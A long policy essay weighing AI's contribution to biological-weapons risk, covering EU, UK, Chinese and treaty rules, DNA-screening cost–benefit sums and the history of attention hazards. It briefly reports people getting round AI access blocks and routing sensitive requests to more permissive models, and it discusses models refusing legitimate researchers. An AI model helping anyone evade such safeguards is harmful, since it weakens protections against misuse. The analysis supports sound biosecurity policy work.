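The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) and stricter ones for any that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

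A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, and one is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The definition covers both lowering the barriers for malicious people and increasing the harm they could do, the two effects that Sandbrink distinguished.

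Signatories to the code set levels of risk in advance, mostly in terms of what a model can do, then test each model against those levels and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted capability thresholds voluntarily, and the code lets a regulator check whether a company keeps to its own. But the company still chooses the thresholds, and the regulator has to rely on tests that can no longer rule out danger.

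The EU AI Act's preamble justifies including biological weapons on the grounds that international approaches have identified a "need to pay attention" to how barriers to entry can fall, which is evidence of awareness. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so the Commission doesn't have to show that any model has made an attack more likely.

Most biological design tools fall outside these duties. Evo 2, the DNA model that helped to write working bacteriophage genomes, is a good example. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per unit of data, training took:

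6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold. Evo 2 probably doesn't count as a general-purpose model at all, because the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as a criterion. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A November 2025 article listed on the Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* page is titled "Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law — For Now". The gap has narrowed because large language models, which the Act covers, can now do some protein design themselves.

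### The proposed Biotech Act

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) is a proposed regulation meant mainly to help European biotechnology companies grow. Its statement of reasons includes figures on venture capital, clinical trials and stock market listings, but only two sentences on biosecurity, with no figures. According to the first, biotechnologies bring new risks because wider access to them "increases their potential for misuse". According to the second, different or missing national screening rules raise costs, put some competitors at a disadvantage and weaken prevention.

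The Commission claims here that a risk has grown, but it attributes the growth to access to biotechnology and doesn't mention AI as a cause. Its complaint about uneven rules would be just as valid if the risk had not changed in 20 years.

An annex to the proposal lists sensitive technologies and synthetic sequences that would be controlled and have to be traceable. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, recommends going further and adopting procedures like those for the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. People would need a licence to receive products of concern. Suppliers could then check for a licence instead of judging each customer's honesty, which would particularly help small firms. But a public authority would have to assess customers instead, and a legitimate laboratory without a licence would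 have to wait for one.

News about the Act, which is a regulation, is easily confused with news about the separate directive that accompanies it. The directive would loosen the rules on genetically modified microbes and has moved faster, but the votes on it did not make DNA screening compulsory. Health ministers agreed their position on the directive on 16 June 2026, the day they held their first policy debate on the regulation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The European Parliament adopted its position on the directive in November, and *GM microbes* (2026), by Save Our Seeds, which campaigns against loosening the rules, gives 7 December as the date of the first negotiations on a final text.

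The regulation containing the biosecurity rules was still a proposal when a committee of Austria's upper house debated it in October. All the parties broadly welcomed its aims, but the members quoted in OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) worried about bureaucracy, skilled workers, lower standards, laboratory-grown meat and the transfer of powers to the Commission.

RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) models the effects of three policies over ten years, allowing for attempts to avoid the rules by ordering from outside the EU.

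| Policy | Estimated benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU funding and procurement | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory screening | €4.6 billion |

The middle option resembles the American policy of November 2026, and in this model it provides roughly a quarter of the benefit of a mandatory rule. Benefits grow faster than coverage because wider screening also deters attempts and leaves determined buyers fewer suppliers to try.

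The euro figures depend on assumptions about very rare disasters, so they are much less certain than the ranking. Sentinel Bio, which wants more suppliers to screen, also commissioned the study. But RAND Europe estimates that mandatory screening would avoid losses worth about six times its cost, so the rule would cost more than it saved only if the assumed losses were more than about six times too high.

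### Guidance and testing in the United Kingdom

Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy commits the government to preventing the misuse of engineering biology. The government followed it in October 2024 with voluntary guidance for buyers and sellers of synthetic DNA. The guidance, *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, states that easier access to DNA, together with AI and growing expertise, "may exacerbate the risks". A separate government policy paper says that wider access "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk". Very few other official texts indicate even roughly how large the change is, but this one addresses access to DNA and doesn't estimate what AI adds.

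In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked ministers what they thought of a cost-benefit analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which found that each £1 spent on screening avoids £3.50 in losses. The minister, Lord Vallance, replied that officials had invited the think tank to present its work and were monitoring how many people followed the guidance. He gave no opinion on the figures and did not commit to legislating (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). The science department has also worked with RAND Europe on a survey of DNA users about screening policy, which suggests it is at least studying its options.

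The UK government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models for dangerous abilities, including in biology, and tries to break their safeguards. Developers give it access by agreement. It can warn a company about a weakness before release, and the risk falls if the company fixes it. But it has no power to stop a release, and when it tests an open model that people have already downloaded, it can only raise awareness of the risk.

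In a February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought that releasing a biological or chemical agent with a model's help would still take expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities. More generally, it judged an AI catastrophe that killed thousands of people in Britain unlikely within three years, though it couldn't rule one out. The committee had little data, but because it specified a level of harm and a period, a later committee could ask the same question and see whether the answer had changed. The questions in Congress don't allow that comparison.

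### China and New Zealand

China's Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. It sorts biotechnology research by risk. High-risk and medium-risk work requires official approval or registration, and only organisations established in China may do it. Buyers must register purchases of listed equipment and biological agents so that the authorities can trace them, and individuals may not buy these items. These rules resemble the licensing that the EESC wants for Europe.

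The law doesn't explicitly require suppliers to screen DNA orders, though according to ChinaTalk, some of its sections could plausibly support such a rule. Two of the largest Chinese suppliers, BGI and GenScript, belong to an international industry group whose members commit to screening. China already verifies most people's identities for other purposes, which could make customer checks easier than elsewhere.

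Chinese standards officials published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework warns that AI could spread knowledge useful for biological and other weapons, and the first version advises developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training. This advice resembles Pannu's proposal to Congress on pathogen data, but the framework is only guidance. ChinaTalk writes that leading Chinese models match Western ones on tests of biological ability but have much weaker safeguards.

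New Zealand is also working on screening, and Hopkins treats its efforts as parallel to Britain's and the EU's. She suggests that American rules may do more than diplomacy to spread screening, because foreign suppliers will adopt it to keep their American customers. This could matter a lot to a small country, which can't offer suppliers a large market.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Almost every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development and possession of biological weapons since 1975. The ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so a weapon designed with AI is as illegal as any other. A legal study, *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026), argues that the treaty also covers synthetic DNA, that members are therefore obliged to control it, and that they should do so through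 screening.

If that is right, many governments have neglected a duty that long predates concern about chatbots. The treaty requires members to take "any necessary measures" at home to prevent the development of biological weapons, but it lets them decide what is necessary. Governments that prefer voluntary screening evidently read it less strictly. There is no inspectorate to settle the question because the members have never agreed on a system for verifying compliance.

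Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in December 2022 to discuss verification, scientific developments and other ways to strengthen the treaty. These discussions have covered AI as both a danger and a possible remedy. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He didn't explain how it would work. Software might help analysts search trade records, publications or satellite images for signs of a hidden programme, but inspectors would still need the right to enter laboratories.

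### Three places to intervene

Governments can regulate AI models, DNA orders or laboratories, and their choice affects how much they need to know about AI.

| Measure | What it regulates | Binding? | Reason in the official text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model | Yes | Others have identified a "need to pay attention" |
| EU Biotech Act | The DNA order and sensitive technologies | Not yet law | Wider access "increases their potential for misuse" |
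| UK guidance | The DNA order | No | AI and other developments "may exacerbate the risks" |
| China's AI framework | The model and its training data | No | AI could spread knowledge about weapons |
| China's Biosecurity Law | The laboratory and its purchases | Yes | National security and public health |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Governments, which must control what happens on their territory | Yes, but without inspectors | The danger of the weapons themselves |

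Rules on AI models are justified only if the models add to the existing risk, so regulators need evidence of how much they add to decide how strict the rules should be. The case for controls on laboratories and DNA orders depends much less on that evidence, but those controls may come too late to help if a model leads someone towards a method that needs no controlled material.

### Suppliers and models in other countries

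More than 700 companies supply synthetic DNA or RNA, according to a page by the biosecurity nonprofit IBBIS, reproduced on Longterm Wiki. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count. ChinaTalk also reports that firms with roughly 80% of global capacity already screen voluntarily, but a person with bad intentions can look for a supplier that doesn't.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 100 suppliers screen perfectly and report every attempt. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 20% chance of getting the material. If a new law raises the number that screen to 95, that chance falls to 5%. But an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen has a close to 100% chance before and after the law. The law therefore does most to stop careless or poorly informed attackers, who may also be the people a chatbot helps most. Stopping better-informed attackers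 requires action in the countries where the five suppliers that still don't screen operate.

A government can extend its reach by forbidding domestic laboratories to buy from foreign firms that don't screen, as the United States now does for scientists with federal life sciences funding. It can also require every firm that sells to its residents to screen, wherever the firm is based. RAND Europe estimates that the benefits of European screening would rise by roughly half if international suppliers also changed their practices elsewhere. But neither rule covers orders between buyers and suppliers abroad, and an epidemic that began with such an order could still spread to even the country with the strictest law.

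Open models are harder to control than DNA because they can be copied almost for free and don't pass through customs. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU, and it doesn't exempt open models that pose a systemic risk. The Commission could fine such a developer or order it to withdraw a model from the European market, but it couldn't delete copies already downloaded or stop someone outside Europe from using one. Three of the four highest open-weight scores in Reflection AI's comparison of biology tests came from Chinese companies' models, so restricting only American developers would leave much of this knowledge available. People can also reach closed models from places where the developer tries to block access, as they did with Claude in Anthropic's five biological cases.

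ChinaTalk wanted DNA screening on the agenda of the AI talks between the United States and China. It distinguishes agreements that work only if both sides act together, as in arms control, from steps that each country would want to take anyway and can show to the other. Screening is the second kind, because a country that screens orders is somewhat safer even if the other doesn't, and it gives up little. That makes screening an easier subject than limits on AI development, where each side would fear that the other was cheating.

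In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). There is no public sign so far that they have discussed biological risk. The channel could carry a warning about a biological attack that involved AI, but only after the DNA for the attack had been shipped.

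## Acting before it is known whether the risk has changed

Governments are making rules on DNA orders, AI models and biological data before anyone has established whether AI has made an attack more likely. Some people want strict measures now, because the harm could be vast and proof may come too late. Others want better evidence first, because rules based on a mistaken view of the threat waste money and hold back research. A third group would start by fixing gaps in general biosecurity that exist with or without AI.

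### Acting early

Most people who want early action don't claim that AI has already raised the risk. The executives and scientists who signed the open letter of June 2026 asked Congress to require DNA screening because of "a real possibility" that knowledge barriers will erode. In 2023, Alstott proposed six measures to the Senate before RAND had finished its experiment.

The best argument for acting before the evidence is clear is that both research and policy take a long time. By the time Active Site's results appeared, developers had released newer models than the ones it tested, and attacks are too rare to show quickly whether the risk has changed. President Biden ordered a screening framework in October 2023, and the policy that replaced it takes full effect in October 2027. A government that waited for proof and then took four years to act would leave people exposed the whole time, and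 neither an epidemic nor the release of an open-weight model can be reversed.

This argument justifies too much. If the possibility of vast harm were enough to justify action, it would have justified strict controls on most advances in biology since the 1980s. It would also justify a measure that barely reduces the risk as readily as one that halves it.

### Waiting for better evidence

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s people have claimed that each new technology, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, would let untrained people make biological weapons. She thinks these claims are usually based on a single early stage of the work. Turning a designed agent into a weapon takes other skills and a team that can fit the stages together. An AI tool could therefore make the design much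 easier while leaving the chance of a successful attack almost unchanged.

She also warns that policies based on fear may restrict useful medical and industrial technology and fund costly programmes that don't work. She cites several biosecurity projects that followed the attacks of September 2001.

Governments can act on biological risk while they wait for evidence on AI. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes helping more countries run export controls, which force a secret programme to assemble equipment from different sources that may not work together. She would also add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, since the threat of a visit has led past programmes to stop work or move. Any rules on AI should be based on observing scientists as they use the tools, to learn what they can do with them and where they get stuck.

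*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) also argues for studying the whole chain of steps. It recommends that governments fund better threat models and experiments, and not mandate tests that lack scientific validity. Its finding of no immediate risk covers only older models, but its advice on testing still holds because nobody can yet convert a benchmark score into a probability of harm.

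People who favour early action can reply that evidence about scientists using last year's models will always be out of date. They can also point out that several false alarms don't show that the next one will be false, particularly when AI answers questions and earlier technologies didn't. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that a beginner can't tell which answers are wrong. The analysis of laboratory transcripts from 2025 supports her, but it also found that newer models make fewer serious mistakes.

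### Putting general biosecurity first

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) starts from the premise that pathogens and toxins can already cause great harm without AI. It traces two routes to that harm, a deliberate attack and an accident in a legitimate laboratory, and lists measures that could interrupt each. These include safeguards on AI models, which address only some of the danger. Disease surveillance, laboratory safety rules and controls on materials can work whether or not the person involved used a chatbot.

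She finds large gaps in American oversight. Most of it applies only to research with federal funding, and the main exception is the programme that registers laboratories working with listed dangerous agents. The government also has not clearly defined which outcomes concern it, so officials struggle to rank threats or test whether a safeguard works.

Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, welcome the money and interest that AI has brought to the subject, but worry that the debate could narrow everyone's view of the threat so much that they overlook other risks.

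This position answers those who would wait for evidence about AI, because officials don't need that evidence to close a gap that already exists. It also answers those who would act early, because many of the measures they want, such as DNA screening, are general biosecurity anyway. But general defences can fail in ways that only people studying AI would notice, as the screening software did when it missed redesigned proteins. General biosecurity has also struggled to win support. American screening guidance was voluntary for more than a decade, until an executive order about AI made following it a condition of federal grants.

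### When the dispute about AI matters

A simple calculation can show which decisions depend on whether AI has raised the risk. Let B be the yearly probability of a catastrophe without AI, A the increase that AI causes, and L the loss if a catastrophe happens. A measure that removes a share r of the risk is worth its yearly cost C if:

r × (B + A) × L > C

The cost should include research that the measure delays or prevents, as well as money.

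Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline probability is 0.2% a year and the loss would be $1 trillion. AI has added either nothing or 0.3 percentage points, and nobody knows which. Two measures would each remove 10% of the total risk, but one costs $100 million a year and the other $300 million.

| | Cheaper measure | Dearer measure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $100 million | $300 million |
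| Yearly benefit if AI has added nothing | $200 million | $200 million |
| Yearly benefit if AI has added 0.3 points | $500 million | $500 million |
| Worth having? | Yes, in both cases | Only if AI has raised the risk |

Legislators who disagree completely about how much AI has added to the risk should still all vote for the cheaper measure. The more expensive one is justified only if the total risk is at least 0.3%, which would mean AI has added at least 0.1 percentage points. Votes on that measure should therefore depend on whether legislators think AI has added that much.

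Legislators can justify the more expensive measure without proof that AI has increased the risk. If they think there is a one-in-three chance that AI has added 0.3 points, the expected increase is 0.1 points and the measure breaks even. A higher chance favours acting. This is a more disciplined form of the early actors' argument, because they have to state how likely the increase is and how much of the risk their measure would remove.

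The same figures can be used to estimate the value of better evidence. At a 40% chance, the more expensive measure has an expected benefit of $320 million a year, so adopting it gains $20 million a year on average. If a study could settle whether AI has raised the risk, legislators would keep the measure only if its benefit exceeded its cost. They would then have a 40% chance of gaining $200 million a year, an average of $80 million, so the answer is worth $60 million a year more than adopting the measure without it. Legislators can adopt the measure while they pay for the study, and repeal it if AI turns out to have added nothing to the risk. Waiting makes more sense when a measure is hard to reverse or costs a lot to set up.

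The invented figures may understate the case for early action for two reasons. A law passed today will apply to future models, so A should be the average increase over the years the law is in force. And a loss that could reach millions of deaths might justify paying more than the expected value, as people do when they buy insurance. But the figures may also overstate the case, because the calculation treats r as known and advocates of a measure tend to be optimistic about how much it will achieve.

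### Screening, and the case of horsepox

DNA screening comes closest to the cheaper measure in the table. The best evidence that it was needed before modern chatbots is that a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta made horsepox, an extinct virus, from synthetic DNA in 2016. Horsepox is harmless to people but related to the virus that causes smallpox. The work became public in 2017, and Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* put its cost at about $100,000 plus labour.

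Experts disagreed about how much easier it became to make smallpox once the method for synthesizing horsepox was published. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publication lowered the technical hurdles. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, thought that such work would remain technically challenging even after publication, and that this would limit misuse by some kinds of attacker. Both can be right, because a published method may save a skilled virologist months and still be useless to a beginner.

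The experiment made people aware that a capable team could already do this. Publishing the method probably changed the risk as well, because it gave other capable people information they hadn't had, although nobody measured how much it helped them.

*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) treats the case as an information hazard, meaning true information that someone could use to cause harm. The published methods led to press coverage that spelled out the implications for a much wider audience. Four years before the release of ChatGPT, the article also cited the case as ample reason to improve DNA screening, which then left out most firms and couldn't reliably stop someone from assembling a dangerous virus.

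RAND Europe estimates that mandatory screening in the EU would save about six times its cost. Someone who doubts that AI has added any risk could therefore still support the rule, unless AI accounted for more than five-sixths of the assumed risk. The British estimate of £3.50 saved for each £1 spent leaves a smaller margin, but screening there would still cover its cost if only 29% of the assumed risk were real.

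### Testing duties and limits on data

Duties to test AI models and add safeguards are different, because a safeguard on a model can remove only risk that the model adds. The baseline drops out of the calculation, which becomes:

r × A × L > C

With the invented figures above, safeguards that removed 10% of AI's contribution would be worth $300 million a year if AI had added 0.3 points, and nothing if it had added none. Someone who thinks chatbots only repeat information already available in libraries should therefore oppose paying much for these safeguards.

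But testing also produces information, so people who want better evidence have a reason to support it. California's law mostly requires developers to disclose their methods and results, which costs them little compared with training a model. A rule banning the release of any model above a set score would be much harder to justify, because a model that scores high on a question benchmark may not help an attacker much. Peppin and colleagues' warning about invalid tests applies more strongly to such a ban than to a disclosure requirement.

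Limits on biological data are the hardest of the three to judge. Pannu gave no estimate of r for the controls she wanted on sensitive pathogen data. Scientists can also use such data without AI, so part of the benefit might come from lowering the baseline risk. The limits would burden vaccine and drug researchers, who might wait months for access or never apply.

Data limits can be reversed, an advantage that the yearly calculation misses. Once thousands of people have downloaded a dataset, a government can't withdraw it. This is a good argument for withholding a short list of datasets while researchers study the danger, and for reviewing that list regularly. The argument becomes a poor one if the list grows and nobody ever removes anything from it, because the country doesn't get back the research it loses to each year of delay.

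### What refusals cost researchers

Safeguards already cause some problems for scientists, because models sometimes refuse legitimate questions. In SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model correctly answered 99% of safe requests and refused 66% of high-risk ones. But virologists, vaccine developers and biosecurity researchers are among the people who most need to ask high-risk questions.

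Suppose, again with invented figures, that legitimate users send a million biology requests a month, of which 990,000 are plainly safe and 10,000 concern dangerous pathogens. At SecureBio's rates, the model would refuse 9,900 of the safe requests and 6,600 of the pathogen requests. Specialists in dangerous pathogens would send 1% of the requests and receive 40% of the refusals. If the developer raised its refusal rate for high-risk requests to 90%, to match the strictest models, these specialists would receive 9,000 refusals a month.

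The refusal rate alone doesn't measure how much refusals disrupt research. A researcher who rephrases a question loses a minute, while one who gives up on a useful analysis may lose weeks. Some will switch to a more permissive model, as the operator of a resale platform did in Anthropic's first biological case by sending sensitive requests to other companies' models. Switching weakens the safeguard as well as inconveniencing the user.

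Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate scientists by checking who the user is, as DNA suppliers do. OpenAI introduced a special access programme for vetted life scientists in 2025. Such checks favour people at well-known institutions, because scientists at small companies or in poorer countries may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate. They also offer little protection against trusted insiders. The FBI concluded that one such insider, the US Army scientist Bruce Ivins, carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

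### The 1995 debate about bomb instructions

Congress faced a similar choice about dangerous information in the early years of the public internet. In May 1995, three weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on bomb-making instructions online. Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, wanted to make distributing them a crime. Opponents replied that libraries and bookshops already held the same material. Murdick made a similar point about chatbots to the Senate in 2023.

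Congress asked for evidence before it legislated on bomb-making instructions. A 1996 law required the Justice Department to study them, and the department reported the following year that they were easy to obtain in print and online. Investigators had also found that some suspects had bomb-making literature. These findings didn't show that the internet had led to more bombings, since a suspect without it might have gone to a library.

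In 1999 Congress passed a narrow version of Feinstein's proposal. The law made it a crime to teach or distribute instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use the instructions for a violent federal crime, or to give the instructions to a person known to intend such a use. Chemistry teachers and publishers could carry on as before, and Congress did not have to decide how much the internet had added to the risk.

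The comparison gives some support for waiting, because four years of study and argument produced a rule that put little burden on legitimate users. But waiting four years was safer with bombs, which can't spread between cities as a virus can. A rule about intent would also do little about chatbots, since a developer that releases a model doesn't intend a crime and seldom knows what a user is planning. Developers can, however, filter a chatbot's answers before anyone sees them, which nobody could do for the web in 1995.

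### How warnings can attract attackers

The number of would-be attackers is fixed in the calculation so far, but public discussion of a danger can change it. The clearest documented case of an attention hazard comes from al-Qaeda. In late 2001 the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said had come from the office of Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief. One contained a message dated 15 April 1999 to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda.

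Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book on biological and chemical weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes him as writing that, although these weapons are extremely dangerous, al-Qaeda noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, he wrote, by often voicing the worry that such weapons were simple to make from materials that are easy to get.

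Al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and exaggerated how many people in Washington the same amount of anthrax could kill. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, instead said that al-Qaeda became interested after Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in 1995. Both accounts could be true, since the attack could have made the group curious and the warnings could have persuaded it that the work was easy. Al-Zawahiri's message deserves more weight than a public boast because he was writing privately to a colleague, but it is still one man's explanation of his own interest.

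The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest approach, but the microbiologist the group recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and his replacement had only a bachelor's degree. The group abandoned its laboratory after the American-led invasion in October 2001. The warnings seem to have led to more attempts without giving anyone the ability to succeed.

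The content of a warning may matter as much as how often it is repeated. Al-Zawahiri picked up the claim that biological weapons were easy to make. Covid-19 showed the world how much damage a virus can do, but it did not suggest that making one was easy. The research Righetti cites found no sign that the pandemic made biological weapons more prominent in jihadist thinking. If terrorists become interested because they hear that the weapons are easy to make, a headline that a chatbot makes bioterrorism easy is more hazardous than an accurate report that most novices with a chatbot failed.

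### How repetition feeds concern

Repeated coverage can also persuade the public and officials that a danger is growing when the evidence hasn't changed. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this happens. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Each report makes an example easier to recall, so more people express concern, which leads to more reports. Some people take the general alarm as evidence of danger, while others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem careless about a threat to life.

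Lentzos and colleagues trace a sequence in 2023 that fits this description fairly well. OpenAI released a safety document on GPT-4 that discussed biological misuse. A few weeks later, *Science* published a news story about the classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to look for information on pandemic viruses, and many other reports followed. By November, British prime minister Rishi Sunak had warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, participants at an international summit had echoed the concern, and President Biden had signed his executive order.

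The exercise had no comparison group, so it was weak evidence. Someone who read ten articles about it might mistake them for ten separate pieces of evidence. The governments acted after the exercise, but that doesn't prove it influenced them, since they also had other advice and, in some cases, secret intelligence.

A cascade can also spread reassurance. Many more people heard Active Site's result of "no significant uplift" than heard about its wide margin of error. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that a cascade sometimes draws attention to a real danger that officials had neglected. The amount of public discussion is therefore a poor guide to whether a risk is large or small.

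### When attention leads to action

Attention can reduce a risk if it leads someone to add a safeguard. The researchers who found the gap in DNA screening software in 2023 helped its makers fix it before publishing their findings in 2025. Batalis suggests that publicity can also deter attacks. If a government shows that it can detect an outbreak quickly and trace its source, potential attackers may decide that they would fail or be caught.

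The net effect of a public warning depends on how many extra attempts it prompts and how much protection it adds. Suppose a warning leads 10% more people to try, and the safeguards that follow make each attempt 30% less likely to succeed. The risk then falls by 23%, because 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77. If no safeguards follow, the risk rises by 10%.

Measures taken after a warning can also add to the danger. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government spent heavily on biodefence research, and new high-containment laboratories were built across the country. These laboratories work at biosafety level 3, for agents such as anthrax, or level 4, for agents such as Ebola. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, they offered hope of a better response to an attack but could also become a source of materials or training for one.

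The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated the expansion in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009). The report counts seven operational level-4 laboratories in June 2009, up from five in 2004, with more planned or under construction. The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight* cites the report's figure of 1,362 level-3 laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2008. Nobody knew the full number, because laboratories that didn't handle listed agents didn't have to register.

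In 2007 GAO told Congress that the number of level-4 laboratories had risen from five before the 2001 attacks to 15, but the 15 included at least one that was still being planned. The number of working laboratories did grow, but much more slowly than GAO's figures implied.

More laboratories mean more people with access to dangerous agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in a million with such access would misuse it in a given year. The yearly chance of misuse would be 0.5% with 5,000 people and 1.5% with 15,000. Insider misuse is a real concern. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the government responded to an insider attack by giving many more people access to dangerous agents.

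The expansion may still have made Americans safer overall, through vaccines, treatments and faster diagnosis. GAO couldn't tell, because each agency had built what it thought it needed and no agency was responsible for assessing the combined risk. No one had evaluated the staff vetting schemes introduced since 2001 to guard against insiders, either.

People who want to prioritise general biosecurity have to take this history seriously, because biodefence research is part of general biosecurity. The history also supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning about programmes that governments start in a hurry. A rule on DNA purchases can lapse if it proves unnecessary, but a laboratory may operate for decades, and the people who trained there keep their skills after it closes.
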